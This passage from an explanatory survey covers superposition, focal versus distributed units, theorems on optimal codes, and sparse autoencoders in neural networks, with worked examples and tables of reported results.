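Even when the axes are special, a layer may have too few units to give every feature its own. Superposition then lets features share units, but this causes some *interference*, in which one feature disturbs the reading of another.

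The earlier code for three colours in two units shows how this works. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−½, √3/2) and blue at (−½, −√3/2), and each colour is now either present at full strength or absent. To read a colour, the network adds the two units' activations, weighted by that colour's coordinates. The colour adds 1 to this sum if it is present, and each other colour present subtracts ½. ReLU then sets negative results to 0.

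| Colours present | Code | Outputs for red, green, blue | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| red | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The network makes errors only when two or more colours are present, because ReLU removes all the interference from a single colour. The alternative is to give red and green their own units and ignore blue, always guessing its average value. If each colour is present with probability p, independently of the others, this code has an average squared error of p(1 − p). The shared code has an error of ½ when two colours are present, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), and 3 when all three are, which has probability p³. Its average error is therefore 1.5p²(1 + p).

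| Chance that each colour is present | Error with two dedicated units | Error with three shared directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

The shared code is better when each colour is present less than a third of the time. If each colour is present with a small probability p, ignoring blue gives an expected error of about p, while the shared code gives only about 1.5p², from colours appearing together. Without ReLU, sharing would never be worthwhile, because red alone would produce outputs of 1, −½ and −½, so even a single colour would cause errors.

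Superposition doesn't always make the focality count large. If each colour is present 10% of the time, a cut-off of 0.5 on the second unit is wrong about green only when green and blue are both present, so it is 99% accurate. Using both units raises the accuracy to 99.9%. For green, M_0.99 is therefore 1 and M_0.995 is 2. However, always answering "no" would already be 90% accurate.

Elhage and colleagues (2022) found the same trade-off in trained networks. Their networks had five units for 20 features and represented only the five most important features when features were common. As features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When the hidden units used ReLU, more units carried several features as features became rarer, though one network could contain both shared and dedicated units. Interference also made networks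 with superposition more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful changes to their input.

### How many features can be present at once

More recent mathematical work shows how far this sharing can go. In one example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, 25 units hold 50 features, whose directions overlap by exactly 1/7, some positively and some negatively. Suppose k features are present, each with strength 1. A feature that is absent can receive at most k/7 from interference, while one that is present keeps at least 1 − (k−1)/7. A single cut-off is certain to separate the two groups if

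k/7 < 1 − (k−1)/7

which is true for k up to 3. The network can apply the cut-off by subtracting a constant from each sum before ReLU, which is why the networks in these experiments learn negative constants.

The limit of three applies to the worst possible combination, and larger combinations often work. In the researchers' example, a cut-off of 6/7 correctly picks out six features that are present together. More generally, they prove that with well-chosen directions in a layer of d units, the number of features that can be present together grows in proportion to √d if the code must work for every combination. If it must work only for nearly all combinations, the number can grow in proportion to d/log n, where n is the total number of features.

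These codes depend on a cut-off to remove the interference. A weighted sum that gave exactly 1 or 0 without a cut-off would be much harder to find. Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, tested both methods on two older sets of word vectors, GloVe and word2vec. A weighted sum with a cut-off separated the words perfectly for most properties, but no property had a weighted sum that gave exactly 1 or 0 for every word.

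### When the optimal code is linear

The toy-model studies assume that features have directions and examine how a network arranges them. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when the best possible code would have directions at all, and when those directions would be the axes.

They assume that n underlying variables, such as an object's size and colour, produce each input through an unknown but reversible process. A network with m units learns to predict the input's label. The true log-odds of any two labels (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are a weighted sum of the variables. The number of independent combinations of variables that affect the labels is n′.

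Their first theorem shows that if the network has at least n′ units, every optimal code is linear in the variables, apart from any activity that doesn't affect the outputs. The network's log-odds are weighted sums of its units. If its predictions are perfect, these sums must equal the weighted sums of the variables for every pair of labels, and together these equations mean that the units must be linear in the variables. The theorem rules out tangled codes, but it doesn't favour focal codes, because any rotation of a linear code is also linear.

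With fewer than n′ units, the optimal code is nonlinear except in special coincidences. A linear code with too few units must ignore some change in the variables that affects the labels, so it makes the same prediction for inputs with different true probabilities. A nonlinear code can reduce this error. In experiments with eight variables, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one when both had two, four or six units, and both were nearly perfect with eight or ten.

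The theorem does not apply to superposition, in which features keep their linear directions even though they outnumber the units. The theorem assumes that all the variables can vary smoothly together within some region, and superposition breaks this assumption because it relies on most features being exactly zero most of the time.

### When each unit carries one variable

Zhou and Klindt's third theorem comes closest to explaining focal units. It gives conditions under which each unit carries exactly one variable, multiplied by a positive constant. The network must have exactly as many units as there are variables, and every variable must affect the labels. The variables must be nonnegative and follow an exponential distribution within each label, so that small values are common and large ones rare. The units' activity must also be nonnegative, and its average square (the network's energy)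 must be as small as possible for a fixed total variance within labels. If the variance weren't fixed, the network could reduce its energy by shrinking all activity towards zero.

A small example that ignores the labels shows why. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent exponential variables, each with mean 1 and variance 1. The average square of each is then 2, and the average of their product is 1.

| Code | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total variance | Total energy | Can be negative? |
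|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate | z₁ | z₂ | 2 | 4 | no |
| rotated | (z₁ − z₂)/√2 | (z₁ + z₂)/√2 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| mixed | 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ | 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ | 2 | 5.92 | no |

The rotated code uses no more energy than the separate one, so an energy limit alone wouldn't favor either. But its first unit is negative whenever z₂ is larger than z₁, which violates the theorem's condition that units can't be negative. To avoid negative values, a unit that mixes the variables must add them. Squaring the sum then produces an extra term in z₁z₂, whose average is always positive, so mixing uses more energy. The code that uses the least energy without losing a variable gives each unit one variable and each variable its own unit.

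Zhou and Klindt tested this with five variables, 100 labels and ten runs per condition, each starting from different random weights. They scored axis alignment by pairing each unit with a different variable and averaging the correlations. ReLU networks recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear map, but they were slow to separate them onto single units. *Weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, made a large difference:

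| Weight decay | Runs scoring at least 0.90, out of 10 | Median final score | Median updates to reach 0.90, in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

An optimal code is therefore not always easy for training to find. These runs all lasted a million updates, even though the problem had only five variables.

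The researchers then relaxed the assumptions one at a time, using the strongest weight decay. Moderate correlation between the variables hardly mattered. Randomly reversing the sign of each variable 10% of the time lowered the score from 0.994 to 0.770, and reversing it half the time lowered it to 0.049. This fits the energy argument, because mixing the variables takes no extra energy when z₁z₂ is negative as often as it is positive. A non-negative unit also can't carry a signed variable without distorting it.

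The theorem doesn't explain why the score was still 0.968 without ReLU on the output units. Rotating those units would leave the predictions and the size of the weights unchanged, so neither the training objective nor weight decay can explain why the features lined up with the unit axes. The most likely cause is Adam, the optimiser the researchers used, but they didn't repeat the test with an optimiser whose updates don't depend on the axes.

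### How far this is from a language model

Requiring equal numbers of units and variables is very strict, since a layer with 4,096 units would need exactly 4,096 relevant variables. With one unit fewer, the second theorem applies and the optimal code is generically nonlinear. With one unit more, the output weights can discard some of the activity, and the third theorem no longer guarantees one variable per unit. Nobody knows how many variables are relevant to predicting text, but there are probably far more of them than there are units in any one layer.

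The theorem also requires non-negative units that feed directly into the prediction. In a typical transformer, the vector that feeds into the prediction has both positive and negative values. Researchers usually look for focal features in the feed-forward units, which affect the prediction only through the residual stream. The result shows that single-variable units can be the best code under some conditions, but we can't use it to predict how many such units a language model will have.

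Zhou and Klindt also looked for indirect evidence of the effect in real networks. If different systems recover the same variables on single units, then units that are easy to interpret should have close counterparts in other systems. They found this tendency in all 12 comparisons between image models, and a weaker one between three small language models. In recordings from two monkeys, the correlations were only 0.158 and 0.135, and neither was statistically significant. Even the clearer results support the theorem only modestly, because shared training data or similar architectures could also produce matching units.

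### Recovering variables from a shared code

The fourth theorem covers networks that have fewer units than variables but at least n′ units, where the labels depend on only n′ combinations of the variables. By the first theorem, the optimal code is linear. It also preserves all the information about the variables that determines the labels. If only a few variables are nonzero at a time, that information can be enough to recover all the variables.

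The condition is that no two sparse sets of values produce the same combinations. The three colours fail it if their amounts can be negative. Their directions add up to zero, so equal amounts of red and green have the same code as a negative amount of blue. The code is then unambiguous only when one colour is present at a time, whereas before it allowed two.

In the experiments, eight units carried 16 variables, of which one, two or three were active at a time. A sparse recovery method that was given the directions recovered the variables almost perfectly. Ordinary linear regression explained only about half of their variance, as expected with half as many units as variables. A method that had to learn the directions reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with one active variable, and did notably worse with two or three. Sparse autoencoders are meant for this situation. The variables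 can be recovered, but the theorem does not imply that they lie on single units.

### Holding several things at once

Psychologists had found that having to remember several things at once also pushes a network towards selective units. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once in one set of units. It learned units dedicated to single letters and words, and it learned more of them when it had to hold more words. According to the University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014), a network that stored one word at a time learned units that each responded to many words.

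The "superposition catastrophe" is the ambiguity that arises when several patterns are active at once in the same units and blend together, as when Thorpe's highly distributed code turned a red circle and a red square into a third object. It can happen even if there are plenty of units. In the newer sense, used for the toy models, superposition instead means storing more features than there are units, whether or not those features are ever active together.

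The two ideas are still related, because both depend on how many things are present at once. In the three-colour example, sharing units was worthwhile only when the colours rarely appeared together. A network that must hold several words at once is in the opposite situation, so separate units are better if it has enough of them.

In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues asked whether selective units also help with new words. They made up 1,000 three-part words from 30 letters and letter pairs and trained networks with 200 hidden units to repeat single words or lists of up to nine.

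| Training | Words in vocabulary | Training trials | Recall of new words | Selective units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single words | 30 | 1 million | 81% | none |
| single words | 300 | 1 million | 100% | none |
| lists | 30 | 3 million | very poor | none |
| lists | 300 | 15 million | very good | 33 |

They measured a unit's selectivity for a letter by the gap between its activations for words with the letter and words without it, and counted gaps larger than 0.1. With any such gap, a single cut-off classifies all 1,000 words correctly, so M_1.00 for that letter is 1. For 14 of the 30 letters and letter pairs, at least one unit had a gap of 0.5 or more.

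Bowers and colleagues think the network with a small vocabulary dealt with blended patterns by guessing the most likely combination of familiar words, which made it bad at new words. With 300 words, there were too many combinations for this to work, so the network had to give letters their own units. This was surprising, because many psychologists had thought that networks need distributed codes to generalise.

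The experiment doesn't fully separate vocabulary size from training time, because the network with selective units trained five times as long as the other list network. The researchers had to train it longer to reach the same recall of familiar words. Five repetitions gave the same pattern. The networks trained on lists from the large vocabulary averaged 23.8 selective units, and the others had none.

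They also removed the selective units one at a time. Removing a unit that was more active for a particular letter made the network fail on an average of 25% of the words with that letter and almost none of the others. But a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the effect of removing it. Removing the most selective unit, which had a gap of 0.99 for the letter *i*, caused no errors on words with *i*, while removing another unit for *i*, with a gap of 0.42, made the network fail on all of them.

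Selective units also occur outside recurrent networks and memory tasks. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) gives examples of units in otherwise distributed networks whose activations for one class are clearly separate from those for every other class.

### Training against selectivity

If selective units are useful, discouraging them should make a network perform worse. Leavitt and Morcos tested this on image classifiers in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). They measured a unit's class selectivity by comparing its average activation for the class that activates it most with its average for all other classes. They added this measure to the training objective so that they could reward or penalise selectivity.

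Penalising selectivity did surprisingly little harm. On the CIFAR-10 images, reducing it by a factor of 2.5 didn't affect accuracy, and almost eliminating it lowered accuracy by about 2%. On the harder Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity made a network more than 2% more accurate. Rewarding selectivity made every network tested less accurate.

These networks process one image at a time, so they lack the pressure that produced selective units in Bowers's networks. Class selectivity is also a narrow measure. A unit that responds only to fur would be focal, but it would score low for class selectivity because cats, dogs and bears all have fur. The penalty might therefore not suppress such a unit, or might even favor it over a unit that responds only to cats. The experiments show that image classifiers don't need units dedicated to single classes, but not whether the same is true of the simpler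 features that make up the classes.

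## Methods that make a representation more focal

Ordinary training leaves many features spread over several units. The simplest way to make these features more focal is to choose new axes for a trained network's vectors. Researchers can also rewrite the vectors using more units, or change how they train the network.

### Learning a sentiment axis from labels

Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, had the same aim as the two-SVD method but used labelled words to choose the rotation. Their method, DENSIFIER, learns an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects a word's vector e without changing any distances. A second matrix, P, then keeps only a few of the new units. For sentiment, training minimises

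−α Σ ‖PQ(e_v − e_w)‖ + (1 − α) Σ ‖PQ(e_v − e_w)‖

where the first sum covers pairs of words with different labels and the second covers pairs with the same label. This pushes positive and negative words apart on the chosen units and pulls words with the same sentiment together. Each training step leaves Q slightly off from a true rotation, so the method computes the SVD Q = USVᵀ and replaces Q with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

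In the earlier 45-degree example, the four pairs of sentences with different sentiment are a total of 5.66 apart on rotated unit 1, and the two pairs with the same sentiment are a total of 2.83 apart. Along the diagonal, these totals are 8 and 0. DENSIFIER would therefore make the diagonal an axis, which restores the original sentiment unit.

In real word vectors with 400 units, a single unit ranked words by sentiment better than earlier systems did. On a test of 1,315 words and phrases from Twitter, its ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.654 with the reference ranking, so about 83% of pairs were in the right order, ignoring ties. The best system in the original competition scored 0.626. A unit for word frequency reached only 0.361 on English news, probably because the vectors contain little information about frequency.

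Rothe and colleagues also trained a network to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral.

| Units per word | Accuracy | Training examples per second |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 66.6% | 4 |
| 40 | 66.2% | 85 |
| 4 | 64.6% | 178 |

Neither drop in accuracy was statistically significant. But the network also received scores from sentiment dictionaries as separate inputs, so the table probably understates how much sentiment information the four units lost.

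If a linear probe can read a feature, a rotation can put that feature on a single unit. The rotation turns the probe's direction into an axis, and a cut-off on that axis is then as accurate as the probe. Doing this for several features at once is harder because the axes must be at right angles to each other. Suppose the units are independent and normally distributed, and two features depend on directions 60 degrees apart. If the error is split equally, each axis is 15 degrees from its feature's direction, and a cut-off on its unit classifies each feature with 91.7% accuracy. Rothe and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that sentiment, concreteness and frequency are uncorrelated.

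### Choosing axes without labels

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) looks for axes on which the units are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated. A mixture of independent variables is usually closer to a normal distribution than the variables themselves, so a common version of ICA first whitens the data and then picks the rotation that makes each unit's distribution as far from normal as possible.

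The four sentences with sentiment and tense are already white, so their correlations can't determine the axes, but the average fourth power of the values on each axis can. On the original axes every value is 1 or −1, so this average is 1. After the 45-degree rotation the values are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, and the average is 2. A normal distribution with the same variance has an average of 3. ICA would therefore choose the original axes, because their average is furthest from the normal distribution's.

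ICA could not undo the rotation in the 100-unit example, because those units are normally distributed. Standard ICA, like an SVD, returns uncorrelated units, so it can't separate sentiment and tense into their own units if past-tense sentences tend to be positive.

Rotation helps little once features outnumber units. In the code that represents three colours with two units, the colours' directions are 120 degrees apart, so at most one colour can lie on an axis. If red does, green lies 30 degrees from one end of the other axis and blue lies 30 degrees from the opposite end. A layer with 4,096 units has 4,096 axes under any rotation, so at most 8,192 features can lie on an axis, even if both ends of each are used.

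### From a hundred units to one latent

A *sparse autoencoder* gets around this limit by adding units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to the 512 feed-forward units of a one-layer transformer. Its new units, called latents, numbered between 512 and 131,072 in different runs. For a hidden vector x, latent i has the activation

f_i = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

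where w_i is a list of weights and b and c_i are learned constants. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x as

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

where each d_i is a direction of length 1. Training minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second is an L1 penalty that keeps most latents at zero. No labels are involved.

Suppose a mention of Paris raises each of 100 units by 0.6, each unit has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and half of all sentences mention Paris. One unit identifies these sentences with 62% accuracy, and it takes 31 units to reach 95%. Now suppose a latent has a weight of 0.2 on each unit and a constant of −6, so it activates when the weighted sum exceeds 6. Without Paris, the sum averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2, so the latent activates only 0.13% of the time. With Paris, the sum averages 12,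 so the latent's activation averages about 6. If the latent's direction is 0.1 for every unit, this activation adds back the 0.6 that Paris contributed to each unit. The latent identifies Paris with 99.9% accuracy on its own, so M_0.95 falls from 31 to 1.

The L1 penalty favours using a single latent for the Paris signal. Giving each of the 100 units its own latent would rebuild the signal equally well, but the 100 activations of 0.6 would incur a penalty of 60λ, compared with 6λ for the single latent.

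The latent still depends on all 100 units, so the autoencoder hasn't done quite the same thing as a network that puts Paris on one unit. A linear probe could have learned the latent's weighted sum from labels. The count is lower because the autoencoder has computed that sum in advance and made it one entry in a longer vector.

### Split features and silent latents

The same penalty can make a feature less focal. Suppose some inputs contain both a general feature and a specific one, each with strength 1, in directions at right angles. Representing them with two separate latents incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points along the combined direction incurs 1.41λ, because the combined vector has length √2. The autoencoder therefore reduces the penalty by using the specific latent to represent both features and leaving the general latent inactive on those inputs. Researchers call this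 *absorption*.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give an example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* from an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. They tracked latents that respond to the prefix "a" or to longer prefixes. The table shows how often each latent fired for four two-letter prefixes.

| Autoencoder | Latent | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 latents | "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
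| 2,048 latents | "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 latents | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 latents | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 latents | "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

In the larger autoencoder, the "a" latent misses most of the cases that a more specific latent covers. If the four prefixes are equally common and no latent fires by mistake, the "a" latent has a balanced accuracy of 98% in the small autoencoder but 75% in the larger one. Reaching 94% in the larger autoencoder takes all four latents, so M_0.94 rises from 1 to 4.

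In *feature splitting*, the general latent disappears. If a latent for animals split into ten latents for equally common kinds of animal, each would cover a tenth of the cases, and it would take nine of them to reach a balanced accuracy of 95%.

Both problems depend partly on how many latents may be active at once. Peng and colleagues used *TopK* autoencoders, which keep only the k most active latents for each input. When they raised k in the smaller autoencoders to match the largest ones, the dip in the "a" latent disappeared.

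### How well a few latents do

In real language models, autoencoder latents make features more concentrated, but a single latent is seldom enough to carry a feature. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on eight language models and used the latents to classify texts by sentiment, topic or emotion. The table shows average accuracy over four datasets for five of the models. The last column is for a linear probe on the model's whole hidden vector.

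| Model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

Twenty latents chosen at random scored only 46% to 48%, so the selected ones do carry the features. The single-latent scores understate how well one latent can carry a feature, because two of the datasets involve separating four topics or six emotions, which one latent can hardly do. Single latents do better on yes-or-no questions. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B averaged 76.5% over 113 tasks with the best latent and 81.0% with five.

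Delisle and Tan don't report the accuracy of the best 20 ordinary units, which is also needed to tell whether the autoencoder made the features more focal. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that the autoencoder's advantage could be small, since models' own feed-forward units matched or beat transcoders at sparse probing. But Delisle and Tan worked on the residual stream, where single coordinates may be less informative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), an earlier comparison of latent probes with ordinary baselines, found that different methods performed best on different datasets. On one dataset, the scores ranged from 0.551 to 0.856.

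OpenAI's sentiment unit alone scored 88.5% on the Stanford reviews, while 20 latents scored between 78% and 91% on sentences from the same collection, depending on the model. However, OpenAI's network was trained only on product reviews, where tracking sentiment is more useful.

*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A linear probe on latents had large weights on a few latents and almost no weight on the rest, while a probe on the residual stream had many small weights. The latent probe was easier to interpret but less accurate. Differences in the scale of the units may explain part of the contrast in weights.

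Some features have no suitable latent. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a physics model whose hidden vector has 256 units. A linear probe predicted large errors in the reconstructed direction of a particle, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.925, but no single latent passed the researchers' tests for that property.

The rewriting also loses information. Delisle and Tan found that their autoencoders left 12% to 33% of the variance in a model's activations unexplained when one direction was excluded. That direction held most of the variance because of a few extremely large activations, which carry little information about the text. Including it made the autoencoders seem to explain up to 99.96% of the variance. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better probes either. *SAEBench* (2025) scores autoencoders on several practical measures,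 including sparse probing and absorption. Delisle and Tan cite its finding that a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction accuracy doesn't reliably improve such scores.

### Training for focal units

Bricken and colleagues tried to get the network itself to put features on single units. They allowed only a few units to be active at a time, and in some models only one, but the units still responded to several unrelated things.

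Training can favour a unit that responds to several features over one that identifies a single feature. For example, a network might have one on/off unit to represent four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which should be followed by a different token. If the unit fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly after A, but after B, C or D it has to give each of the three remaining tokens a probability of one third. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit fires for both A and B, the network can always narrow the answer down to two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed unit, even though the best guess from that unit about whether A is present is right 75% of the time, no better than always answering "no".

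The result depends on the loss function. If the network minimised the squared error of its probabilities instead, both arrangements would score 0.5. Bricken and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders train on squared error, so their training doesn't favour mixing features in the same way.

Limiting the connections between units has worked better. If each unit can read from only four others, it can barely use a feature spread evenly over 100 units. Reading four units of the earlier rotated code gives 56% accuracy, while reading the one unit that carries the feature in a focal code gives 100%.

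In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. To close a string with the right quotation mark, one model used one unit that detected quotation marks and another that was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Across a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

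Gao and colleagues showed that training can produce focal units that a network uses, but they estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. They also had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

*Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (Diederich, 2025) proposes a "locality dial" that would let users move a language model between localist and distributed coding. The method would penalise groups of attention weights so that each attention head (the part of a transformer that gathers information from other positions in the text) concentrates on one block of related positions. The model would add new blocks when the existing ones no longer fit the data well.

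Diederich supports the proposal with theorems. They assume that positions in the right block already score higher than all others by some margin δ. If n positions lie outside the block and τ is the temperature, which controls how sharply attention favours high scores, the share of attention on the wrong positions is at most

n e^(−δ/τ) / (1 + n e^(−δ/τ))

With 1,000 wrong positions and a margin of 10τ, that is 4.3%. The theorem assumes such a margin, but it is hard to get a trained model to have one. The blocks also consist of positions in the text, not hidden units. A head could attend to the right words and still output their information in a code spread over hundreds of units, so the theorems don't show that the model's features would be focal.

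### Do people find learned directions easier to understand?

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared single units with learned directions in three online experiments with 481 people. They tested two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each of 80 units per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used *non-negative matrix factorisation* to describe the layer's activity on those images as sums of ten directions with no negative entries. They then chose the direction that was most often the strongest.

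Each participant completed 40 trials, either all on units or all on directions. One side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction, and the other showed nine contrasting images. The participant then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Experiment | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
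| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If the first group of images contains only fish and the second only monkeys, a participant can pick the new fish without noticing what the unit responds to. To prevent this in the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues matched the categories of the contrasting images to those of the first group where they could, though they think the control succeeded only in part. The advantage of the learned directions was statistically significant in all three experiments and tended to be larger in deeper layers.

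They also measured how close each direction d was to a single unit's axis. In a layer with p units, the score is

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. A direction along one axis scores 1, and one spread evenly over all the units scores 0. ResNet50's directions averaged 0.40 and VGG16's 0.45. In a layer with 256 units, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40, so people found directions easier to recognise even though those directions were far from focal in the network's own units.

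The comparison may favour the directions somewhat. Colin and colleagues fitted each direction to images that strongly activated the matching unit, then chose the direction's test images from a set ranked by that unit. A direction could therefore pick out one of several patterns to which the unit responds. The comparison shows that part of a unit's response can be clearer than the whole, but it doesn't show that directions learned from a whole layer would be equally clear, which Colin and colleagues leave to future work. They found that the networks' decisions were about as sensitive to the directions as to the units.

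### Is there a fixed list of features?

All these methods assume that a network's content divides into definite features, which some researchers doubt. Given Thorpe's coloured shapes, an autoencoder with eight latents could learn four colours and four shapes, while one with sixteen could lower its L1 penalty by learning a latent for each object. Reading "red" would then take four latents instead of one, although the network hadn't changed. With enough latents, an autoencoder could have one for each training example.

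A network may also follow a rule without representing it as a feature. For example, a chess program might always move its knights legally because of how its weights combine information about the board. No unit or direction would then stand for the rule, so there would be no representation whose units could be counted.

Peng and colleagues tried to make the question testable by assuming that a text's vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very long list, each with its own direction. They prove that, given enough variety in the texts, this list is essentially unique, in that any shorter list that describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for a single text. They also prove that an autoencoder with too few latents will still recover the most common features, provided it keeps a suitable number active. If their assumptions hold, autoencoders of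 different sizes or trained on different texts should find many of the same features. General features that split as an autoencoder grows should return when it becomes large enough.

They tested these predictions on two embedding models, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger autoencoder. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for the directions of greatest variance. The "a" latent became less accurate as the autoencoders grew, then recovered at the largest sizes.

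These results count against the view that latents are just artefacts of an autoencoder's size. But two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, so they could be up to about 45 degrees apart. That is far closer than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but matched directions can still differ. The theorems also leave an unknown constant in the number of features that should recur, so they don't predict whether the share should be 30% or 90%.

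Delisle and Tan similarly found that only 44% to 68% of latents had a match in another run on the same data that started from different random weights. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match. This was mostly because of the direction with the extremely large activations, which a TopK autoencoder can rebuild from many different sets of latents. When they removed this direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the 50 most important latents recurred in the affected models, but the share of all latents that recurred hardly changed.
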